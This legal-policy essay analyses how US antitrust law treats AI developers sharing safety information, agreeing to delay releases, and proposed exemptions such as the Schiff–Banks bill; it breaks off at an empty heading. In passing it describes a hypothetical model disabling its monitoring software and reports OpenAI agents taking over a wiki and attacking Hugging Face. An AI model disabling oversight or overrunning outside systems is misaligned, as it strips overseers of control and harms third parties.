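Reports of incidents and weaknesses reveal to competitors how a model failed, and sometimes what its developer is building. One case OpenAI published in September 2026 involved an unreleased model that kept summaries of its own work. A competitor could guess from this that OpenAI was preparing a model for long tasks. The rule of reason would probably apply to a private exchange of such reports. The sender can reduce the risk by describing the failure and the repair but not the customer, the product or the launch date. The recipient can restrict the report to its safety and security staff. Hua and Belfield made a similar point about bug bounties, which are rewards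 for reporting flaws in somebody else's system. They argued that a competitor claiming a bounty creates little risk unless it also reveals how its own technology found the flaw.

The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which they kept when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines, may also help if a report describes an attack on a company's computers. But they wrote it years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots, so it is unclear whether it covers every weakness in a model.

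Evaluation results on released models reveal little that a paying customer could not find out. The main exception is a company's explanation of why its model did badly, which might reveal how it trained the model or what it plans to fix next. A court would again apply the rule of reason. The companies can lower the risk by publishing the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and by not discussing future models.

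Agreeing to hide bad results from customers would be much riskier. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, describes a 1986 case in which dentists had agreed not to give insurers the X-rays they asked for. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the dentists' defense that this protected the quality of care. Developers that jointly withheld safety results from the businesses buying their models would be in a similar position.

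Results on unreleased models are riskier because they describe future products. Suppose developer B plans to cut its price by 20% in March because it expects developer A to launch a better model that month. In February, the two companies exchange results from testing whether their new models can carry out cyberattacks. B sees that A's model still fails at most of the programming involved, concludes that A has no better product ready, and postpones the price cut. B's customers keep paying the old price even though nobody has discussed prices. Felstead notes that access to a competitor's unreleased model could allow such inferences.

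A court would probably apply the rule of reason here too, but most of the usual factors would count against the developers. There are few sellers, the information is recent, it concerns a future product, and buyers do not see it. The developers could reduce the risk by giving the results to an independent evaluator. The evaluator might tell B that some new models can find a certain kind of software flaw, without saying whose models they are or how they scored. B might still guess whose they are, because the industry has so few leading companies.

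Hua and Belfield recommended third parties for most kinds of monitoring, provided the third parties do not simply pass the same sensitive information between companies. They cited AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy. In 2008 an EU court upheld a finding that it had broken competition law by helping a cartel in organic peroxides, although it was not active in that market. They were also doubtful about companies lending safety researchers to one another. Contracts, legal training and seating the researchers far from the sales team would all reduce the risk, but people who work together every day still tend to share information.

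Release dates and compute plans are the riskiest information to exchange. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and it is one of their main costs. A competitor that knows a developer's compute plans can estimate how large that developer's next model will be. If it also knows the release date, it can work out how long it can wait before improving its own product. Hua and Belfield thought that advance notice of a release was especially risky, because competitors could use the conversation to agree on a delay.

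In the United States, the rule of reason would apply to the exchange of plans itself. But a plaintiff could also use the exchange as evidence of an agreement to delay, which might be illegal per se. Limiting recipients to safety uses would offer little protection against that claim, so the best safeguard is not to share plans privately with competitors. A developer can instead give its plans to a government or to an independent body that keeps them confidential, or announce them publicly.

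### The withdrawn safety zone and five imaginary developers

Suppose five developers, A to E, have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the market. They want to warn one another about new jailbreaks, and to publish an average number of successful jailbreaks per million conversations. They weight the average by conversations, and each company's share of these equals its share of the market. The table applies the conditions of the 1996 safety zone for surveys:

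| Condition | Result for the five developers |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | They can hire one |
| The data are more than three months old | Possible for the average, but it defeats the purpose of a warning |
| At least five contributors | Met, but only if all five take part |
| No contributor above 25% of the weight | A has 35%, so the average fails; B is exactly at the limit |
| Nobody can identify a contributor's figure | Doubtful, because A has so much of the weight |

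Leaving A out would not help, because only four developers would remain and B's weight would rise to about 38% (25 ÷ 65). Weighting all five companies equally, at 20% each, would satisfy the 25% condition, but the average would then be a poor measure of how often jailbreaks succeed across the industry.

B could also learn a good deal about A from the weighted average. If B removes its own figure, A accounts for about 47% of the remaining average (35 ÷ 75). An increase of 30 jailbreaks per million at A would raise that average by 14 per million, which B could easily notice.

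Falling outside the safety zone would not make the exchange illegal. The agencies designed the zone's conditions for surveys of prices and wages, where old averages can still be useful. A warning about a jailbreak has to be recent and specific, so it would have been outside the zone even in 1996. The 2023 withdrawals therefore removed very little protection from AI developers that wanted to exchange warnings. They made more difference to a developer that wanted to compare its researchers' salaries with those its competitors paid.

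The guidelines the agencies withdrew in 2024 were more relevant. Only D and E, with exactly 20% between them, could have used the general zone for small market shares. But the zone for joint research had no market share limit and instead required three other independent efforts. At least for competition in research, even A and B could have used it for a joint safety project if C, D and E each had the means and the incentive to pursue a close substitute.

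In both years the agencies withdrew a signal of tolerance, not legal protection, since customers and state attorneys general could always sue.

### When shared thresholds become restraints

Developers often set thresholds for their evaluations. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has better safeguards. A company that decides this alone has made no agreement, but comparing thresholds with competitors is an information exchange. The most serious legal risk arises when the companies promise one another to act on the results.

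Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it. Other developers also stop work on similar models until somebody has investigated the danger and put precautions in place. The legal risk differs between the four versions of the scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. There is little risk without an agreement.
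- The developers sign a contract to stop. A court might treat this as an output restriction and apply the per se rule.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
- A law requires them to stop. Obeying it does not violate Section 1.

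In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make companies more likely to keep to a pause, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

The developers could try to avoid the per se rule by citing *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college sports. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason there because teams cannot offer a game without agreeing on some rules. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests might support a similar argument. The comparison is weak, though, because a company can build and sell an AI model without help from its competitors.

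Shared thresholds can also lead to a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. Suppose A, B, C and D persuade cloud companies not to host E's model until it passes their test. They might do this because the model is dangerous, or because it is cheap and popular. E would argue that its competitors wrote the test to keep it out of the market.

Courts allow competitors to set safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But as O'Keefe explains, the Court also recognized that safety standards can benefit competition. The standards should rest on objective expert judgment, and the procedure for setting them should prevent members from using them to suppress competing products. The four developers would therefore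 face less legal risk if independent experts wrote the test, E could take part in the process, and cloud companies remained free to ignore the result.

A sincere concern for safety may help defendants avoid the per se rule. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), chiropractors complained that doctors had agreed not to work with them. The doctors said they were protecting patients from unscientific treatment. A federal appeals court decided that this justification was enough for the rule of reason to apply instead, but the doctors still had to defend the restriction under that rule.

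### Safety as a defense

The main obstacle to a safety defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would produce deceptively low bids, which would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had already chosen competition, and the Court thought that exempting every dangerous product would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

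AI developers would have the same difficulty if they agreed to release models more slowly because competition was making them careless. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no dealings with the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court and risk triple damages to find out.

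The decision is less of a problem for an exchange that leaves each company free to choose its own prices, products and release dates. The companies can argue that safety is part of a product's quality and that the exchange improves it, so they do not have to argue that competition is dangerous. For example, a bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions does not want strangers to trick the model into revealing account details. If five developers exchange jailbreaks and all their models become harder to trick, the bank has better products to choose from.

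European regulators have accepted a similar argument. According to Hua and Belfield, the European Commission in 1994 approved a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would make drivers safer.

A second version of the argument is that buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller analysis of dentists' restrictions on advertising, partly because patients know much less than dentists and could easily be misled. O'Keefe argued that a professional code against building unsafe AI might correct a similar gap in knowledge between engineers and their clients. He thought this made rule-of-reason review of the code plausible, but did not claim that the code would survive it.

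These arguments work only if the benefit reaches the buyers. A safeguard that stops a terrorist from making a biological weapon protects everyone, including people who have never used the model. O'Keefe notes that protecting the wider public does not count as a benefit to competition. The defense is therefore strongest for ordinary product faults and weakest for the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Developers can partly overcome this problem by showing that business customers also want to avoid supplying, or depending on, a model that helps terrorists.

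Treating safety as quality can also help the plaintiff. If customers prefer safer models, developers compete on safety, and a company that has to share every new safeguard has less reason to invent one. The Justice Department made a similar argument about copying in its case against Agri Stats. The argument is weak against exchanging warnings, because companies do not look for new flaws in order to be the only ones that know about them. It is stronger against an agreement to share expensive safety technology.

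### Does antitrust law deter safety exchanges?

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), from the legal research institute LawAI, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow much cooperation or communication between ordinary employees of rival companies. The prediction is widely quoted, but the institute did not support it with a survey or interviews. The paper appeared in July 2024, five months before the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration, so if the prediction was accurate, company lawyers were already nervous while those guidelines were in effect.

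Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, from 2026, offers more direct evidence. It reports that employees of some leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Readers cannot tell how many employees said this or which exchanges they meant. The article also quotes LawAI's prediction in support, so the two sources are not fully independent. Its writers had developed an antitrust exemption proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised on the bill the article recommends. Their involvement is a reason to want better evidence, though it does not make the accounts false.

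Developers have also publicly asked for guidance. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits, and Just Security says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar appeals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors new guidance, says that former antitrust enforcers have asked for it too. These requests show that the companies take the legal question seriously, but not that anyone canceled an exchange, and most large companies would welcome more freedom from antitrust law anyway. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company's work with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver.

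The best evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, but he was speaking publicly about a specific subject he knew well. Commercial rivalry also doesn't explain this hesitation well, since every member loses money when an outsider copies its model.

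The members' caution also fits the law fairly well. Comparing signs of copying, which three members had reportedly begun doing by April 2026, is an information exchange. If they jointly decided to cut off a suspected copier, that might be a group boycott.

LawAI's prediction, however, was too pessimistic about formal arrangements that lawyers had time to design. The forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and by September 2026 they were planning a standards body with Google.

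Antitrust law may discourage informal contact between companies. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw might want to phone a counterpart at another company. According to Just Security, the law is not clear enough for company lawyers to give blanket approval for such calls, and busy researchers may not bother to ask for a review each time. Startups can afford fewer reviews than Google can. Antitrust law therefore probably delays some exchanges and keeps some smaller companies out of them, even though it has not stopped the largest developers from cooperating.

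Fear of antitrust law is easy to confuse with ordinary secrecy. Looking at what companies keep from the public is one way to tell them apart, because a company can publish an incident without making an agreement with a competitor. For example, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, although antitrust law did not prevent it from doing so.

Secrecy was also a problem before the agencies withdrew any of this guidance. Hua and Belfield quote a 2019 report in which OpenAI described trying to find out whether other laboratories were reproducing its GPT-2 language model. OpenAI mostly failed, and attributed this to the custom of keeping unpublished research private.

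Legal caution is hardest to separate from commercial self-interest when the models are unreleased. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared regulators. That is possible, but each company would have had a good commercial reason to keep its next product from a close competitor, whatever the legal risk.

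## Guidance, exemptions and other legal cover proposed by 2026

After the withdrawals, AI developers that wanted legal cover for a safety exchange had four options. The DOJ could review a specific plan. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity and a statute that limits damages for registered research ventures were both still in effect. Congress had also exempted the sharing of cyber threat information in 2015. None of these was designed with AI models in mind. By 2026 the agencies were considering new guidelines, and two senators had proposed a new exemption.

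### The cover that remained

A company can describe a planned arrangement to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter. In October 2014 the department gave one to CyberPoint, a cybersecurity firm that wanted to run a platform called TruSTAR, where companies would exchange anonymous reports of cyberattacks and ways to stop them. The department did not intend to challenge the platform, because the reports were technical and members were not supposed to share competitively sensitive information such as prices.

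Such a letter covers only the plan that the company described, and the DOJ can change its mind later. The FTC, a state attorney general or a customer can still sue. Just Security also objects that the DOJ and the FTC often take months to answer, which is too slow for an engineer who has just found a dangerous flaw. That delay is a good reason not to ask about each report separately. CyberPoint asked once about a whole platform, and its members needed no further letters for individual reports. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same for its information-sharing agreement if its members would let the DOJ publish a description of it.

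The 2014 statement requires no application. The agencies issued it because some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats after their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. It is most useful for technical details such as the internet address an attack came from. The Competitive Enterprise Institute considers it too narrow for AI because it does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning. Like the old safety zones, it does not prevent private plaintiffs or the states from suing.

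The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, including the exchange of research information. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss plus costs. The government publishes a notice of the venture in the Federal Register, so partners who notify give up some secrecy.

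This would suit a planned project, such as a joint program to test new models, but not a phone call between two researchers, who have no written agreement to register. The act also protects standards bodies, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a way to appeal. Even then, it does not protect the companies that take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore face triple damages over the standards authority they were planning, even if the authority qualified.

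The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the strongest protection of the four because it is an exemption. Under the act, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another deal with them. The exemption also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It does not permit exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

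An attempt to steal a model by breaking into its developer's computers fits the 2015 act's definition of a cyber threat well. A model that deceives its own developer probably does not, unless it also attacks a computer system. Distillation is a doubtful case because the copier may only be breaking the terms of service, and a breach of consumer terms alone does not count as a cyber threat.

The act is in force as of early December 2026. A stopgap measure keeps its protections in place only until December 11, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. The act lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. If it lapses again, earlier exchanges will remain protected but new ones will not.

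| Route | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The DOJ's current intentions about one plan | FTC, state and private suits, and anything outside the plan |
| 2014 statement | Reassurance from both agencies about technical cyber threat information | State and private suits, and AI faults that involve no attack |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages after notification | Suits for actual damages, and informal contacts |
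| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exemption from federal and consistent state antitrust law | Most AI risks other than cyberattacks, and new exchanges if the act lapses |

### The inquiry into new guidelines

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. Their questions covered algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing, among other topics. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that month that effective enforcement was possible only "when the rules of the road are clearly outlined". The agencies' attitude had changed since the withdrawal, when they advised businesses to read the law for themselves.

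The original deadline for comments was April 24, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute dated its comment May 21. Just Security lists six commenters, including the research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, that asked for guidance on AI security risks. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

Some antitrust lawyers also wanted the old survey conditions back. For *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should address. One wrote that many lawyers had relied on the 1996 survey statement even more than on the 2000 guidelines. Another wanted guidance on information sharing but thought the agencies did not need to set fixed numbers for contributors and the age of data. Dropping the numbers would respond to the argument that better software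 had made them unreliable, but it would remove what had made the safety zone so easy to use.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the Chamber. Just Security wrote in August that they had issued no guidance on AI security risks, and antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November. No replacement was publicly known in early December, two years after the withdrawal.

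### Three proposals for AI

Three of the most detailed comments came from organizations that generally favor free markets. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against what it considers excessive regulation and hopes a safe harbor would reduce the demand for AI rules. The International Center for Law and Economics applies economic analysis to regulation and worries about enforcement that deters useful cooperation. Alden Abbott, the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, wrote the comment from the Mercatus Center, which describes its research as market-oriented.

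The Competitive Enterprise Institute's proposed safe harbor is the broadest on safety. It would cover attacks as well as ordinary faults such as hallucinations and model drift (changes in a model's performance over time). The institute argues that safety and security are hard to separate, because an attacker who corrupts a model's training data may also make the model less reliable. It wants the agencies to study the overlap and update their 2014 statement.

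The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* relies more on market shares. The center would restore the general 20% safe harbor of 2000 and add one, like the European Union's, for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. If a successful project pushed its partners over the limit, they would keep their protection for two years. The center also wants safe harbors for sharing cyber threat information and AI training data.

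Safe harbors with market share limits would do little for the leading AI developers. Of the five hypothetical developers described earlier, only the two smallest could use either safe harbor together, because every other pair has a combined market share of at least 28%. The research zone that the agencies withdrew in 2024 had no market share limit.

Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026) proposes safe harbors for four kinds of AI collaboration: research, data centers and other infrastructure, technical standards (including safety standards), and information exchanges that help companies compare privacy or security tools. Companies could lower their risk by using independent administrators, removing names, or restricting who sees the data. The proposal sets no market-share limit, so all five developers could qualify.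 But their lawyers would have to judge whether an exchange was "reasonably necessary", which is harder than adding up market shares.

Abbott mainly argues that mistaken enforcement does unusual damage in a new industry, because the products it prevents may never exist. That harm is real, but mistaken leniency does similar harm. If two developers use a safety project to agree to improve their models more slowly, customers never get the better model they would have had.

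| | Competitive Enterprise Institute | International Center for Law and Economics | Mercatus Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Whether the purpose is AI safety or security | Combined market share, with separate protection for some data sharing | Purpose and design of the collaboration |
| Could the largest developers qualify? | Yes | Only for data sharing | Yes |
| Safety standards | Not discussed separately | Rule of reason, if open and nondiscriminatory | Safe harbor |
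| Bare agreements to limit output | Excluded | Excluded if illegal per se | Excluded |

None of the three proposals would therefore do much to protect developers that simply agreed to release models more slowly. Agency guidance also could not stop customers from suing over such an agreement.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5105, a bill that would give companies a defense against private suits too. Robert Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House.

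Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked fairly ordinary on their own. But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers much more than copying. Companies could cooperate against any of six risks:

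- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
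- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill's list leaves out ordinary product faults. If a chatbot invents a company's earnings, for example, its developer usually could not rely on the bill when explaining the cause to competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's safe harbor would cover that exchange.

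The bill contains separate exemptions for sharing and for delays. The sharing exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another an engineer. The delay exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. They would first have to send the DOJ written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

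Both exemptions require an "exclusive purpose", but the definition allows "an insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. A court might accept a minor commercial benefit, but probably not a second motive that mattered to the decision.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a plaintiff could still sue, and the companies would then have to prove that it applies. They would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A company that received information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. These conditions make the exemption harder to abuse but less reassuring to a cautious lawyer, since a company might win only after years in court.

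The bill's sharing exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 cybersecurity act has a similar list, but it also excludes exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, which the bill does not mention. Companies may need to compare suspicious accounts to catch someone copying their models, which is a practical reason not to exclude customer lists. It is harder to see why they would often need to compare product plans. A company that shared its launch date would still have to show that doing so served a security purpose.

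The list of excluded conduct, which includes boycotts, applies only to the sharing exemption. The delay exemption can also cover other companies' models. If three developers and a cloud company agreed to keep a fourth developer's model off the cloud, and notified the DOJ that the model could help terrorists, the ban on boycotts would not apply. The fourth developer's main protection would be the requirement of an exclusive purpose.

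The DOJ also could not release the notices to the public, and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. Secrecy is sensible when a notice describes an unrepaired weakness, but customers and smaller rivals might never learn that an agreement existed, and so could not sue over it. Under the research act, by contrast, the government publishes the partners' names.

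The DOJ could ask a court for an injunction even if the companies had given notice. The exemption would not protect them if they failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the DOJ showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### An incident report and a delayed release

Suppose developer A is testing an unreleased model and the model disables its monitoring software. A sends developers B and C the relevant logs, an explanation of how the model did it, and a fix. The sharing exemption probably applies, because the model reduced its developer's ability to monitor it and the report helps others prevent the same problem. A doesn't need to notify anyone.

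A should leave out the cost of training the model, since the bill does not protect exchanges of cost information. It should also leave out the launch date, which B and C do not need for the repair. B then gives the report only to its security engineers, but C's engineers pass it to the product team, which uses it to plan a competing release. C loses the exemption, but A and B keep it because the limits on use apply to each recipient separately.

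The delay is harder to defend. Just Security notes that a 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of a new frontier model, and that earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Suppose A and B each have a new model that is very good at breaking into computers. Both would like the government to have 90 days, but neither wants to wait while the other sells its model. They agree to wait 60 days beyond the 30-day review, and notify the DOJ before the delay begins.

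A bank learns of the agreement from a newspaper and sues. It shows that the new models would have saved it $500,000 a month, so the two-month delay cost it $1 million and triple damages would be $3 million. A and B must now prove their purpose. Government test results and a record of the flaws they fixed during the delay would help them. But the bank's lawyers find a message in which B's sales director supports the agreement because B's new data center will not be ready for another two months.

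If the court decides that the data center played no real part in B's decision, the exemption applies and the bank gets nothing. If the data center was a substantial reason, B loses the exemption. The court would then treat the agreement like any other and might find it illegal per se. A's position would be unclear if A knew nothing about the data center, because each company must prove its own good faith but both are parties to the agreement.

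The DOJ could also ask for an injunction on the ground that a delay might hurt American defenders, even if A and B were completely sincere. Banks and hospitals could use A's and B's models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a delay could leave them worse off if a Chinese developer is about to release a similar model without safeguards.

Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the bill's protections. That seems right for most incident reports, because the companies have little to gain from a false claim and a recipient that misused one would lose the exemption. It is less convincing for agreed delays, because the companies would know much more than the DOJ about their own models, their customers might not know about the agreement, and a few months without a better product on the market could be very profitable.

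### What happened in the defense bill

The sponsors also tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always enacts. Latta offered a similar provision in the House in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Schiff and Banks submitted theirs as an amendment to the Senate's version on July 13 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", the usual entry for an amendment that senators have submitted but not yet considered.

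The July 13 amendment gave the DOJ more control than the separate bill did ten days later. The exemption would have ended if the Attorney General determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the later bill, the department would have to persuade a court of this. The amendment also protected only exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, while the later bill covers the agreement itself.

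Reports differ about what happened next. On September 15, the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal cited one unnamed person who said the legislation had been folded into the defense bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, though the headline mentions only an attempt. Both reports may be accurate about different stages, because an amendment can enter one version of a defense bill and be dropped in later negotiations.

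The exemption is not law as of early December, and it is unclear whether it is still in the defense bill. The legislative tracker in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on S. 5105 after its introduction. Bloomberg wrote in September that no AI proposal was likely to pass by the end of the year. The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broader exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

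### The case against an exemption

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel whether companies that agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. The panel includes former senior officials of both agencies, so its views deserve some weight. But the Chamber published only seven answers, without names, so readers cannot check whether a respondent advises an AI company or one of its competitors.

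The question was also narrower than the bill. It concerned slowing down or coordinating releases, the riskiest kind of cooperation, so the answers count mainly against the delay exemption. Someone could reject that exemption and still accept one for warning a competitor about a jailbreak.

Several respondents distrusted exemptions in general. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Smaller AI developers could face the same problem if their largest rivals wrote the safety tests. Another respondent preferred that the government regulate frontier models before release, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Regulation would also avoid the antitrust problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

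Others thought existing law was good enough and recommended business review letters, FTC advisory opinions or an independent standards body. Their view is persuasive for arrangements that companies can plan in advance, since developers have already set up an information-sharing agreement and a mutual evaluation. It is less persuasive for urgent contacts between researchers. One respondent asked for "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies, which suggests that delay is a familiar problem.

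One respondent relied on *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for restraining competition. The respondent did not want the agencies to weigh safety against competition, arguing that other social and economic goals would soon follow. This is a strong objection to guidance that tries to approve slowdowns. But it also weakens the respondent's preference for guidance over an exemption, because if judges and agencies may not accept safety as a justification for a slowdown, only Congress can allow one.

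The same respondent preferred guidance because the agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when technology changes. The 2023 and 2024 withdrawals show the disadvantage of guidance that is easy to withdraw. A statute is harder to change, but Congress can limit the danger of an outdated one by including an expiry date, as it did in the 2015 cybersecurity act. The Schiff–Banks bill has no such date. The drawback of an expiry date is that the exemption may lapse. In November, the banks and utilities were asking Congress to renew theirs with less than six weeks left.

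## Autumn 2026: the dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In 2026 the antitrust debate about AI safety, which for several years had mostly been about what rival developers could tell one another, turned to whether they could agree to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic raised the possibility in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design its own successor. Felstead wrote in June that the company expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories.

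### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his own plan on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

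He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
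- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem is in the second step, which combines shared safety standards with a limit on the rate of progress. Competitors may set safety standards together if the procedure is fair, but an agreement to limit progress is an output restriction. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

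Taken literally, a waiver for conversations would protect an exchange of information but not any limits on the pace of development that the companies agreed on afterward. Only Congress could grant a waiver that stopped customers from suing.

### Whether OpenAI disagreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay within hours. Two days later he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. On September 15, Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said much the same about its work with Anthropic and Google. "It's better to try to work together to prioritize safety," he said at a briefing in Washington, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

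Lehane and Amodei were probably talking about different conduct, although their statements sound contradictory. Lehane was describing work that had been under way for several weeks, at least part of which concerned a body to set testing standards. Amodei wanted a waiver only for certain conversations, as part of a plan that included limits on progress. Lehane's comparison with airlines helps show the difference, since airlines do not usually need an exemption to tell one another about engine failures but would need one to agree to fly fewer routes.

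| Conduct | Who decides | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Anthropic alone | No agreement, so no violation |
| Developers write common testing standards | The developers together | Rule of reason |
| Developers limit how fast they improve their models | The developers together | Output restriction, possibly illegal per se |
| Developers obey a speed limit set by statute | Congress | No violation |

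Lehane's position is sound for the second row of the table, as long as the standards do not shut out competitors. It is also consistent with the view of Miller, a lawyer at V&E, that several existing routes give developers different degrees of protection. Neither man's argument shows that the third row is safe.

Altman's position is less clear. He had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and he did not want to delay the work of "providing this confidence". That phrase could mean outside evaluators and safety tests, or it could include the pace of development, a distinction that a careful antitrust lawyer would have wanted him to make.

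### The subscribers' lawsuit

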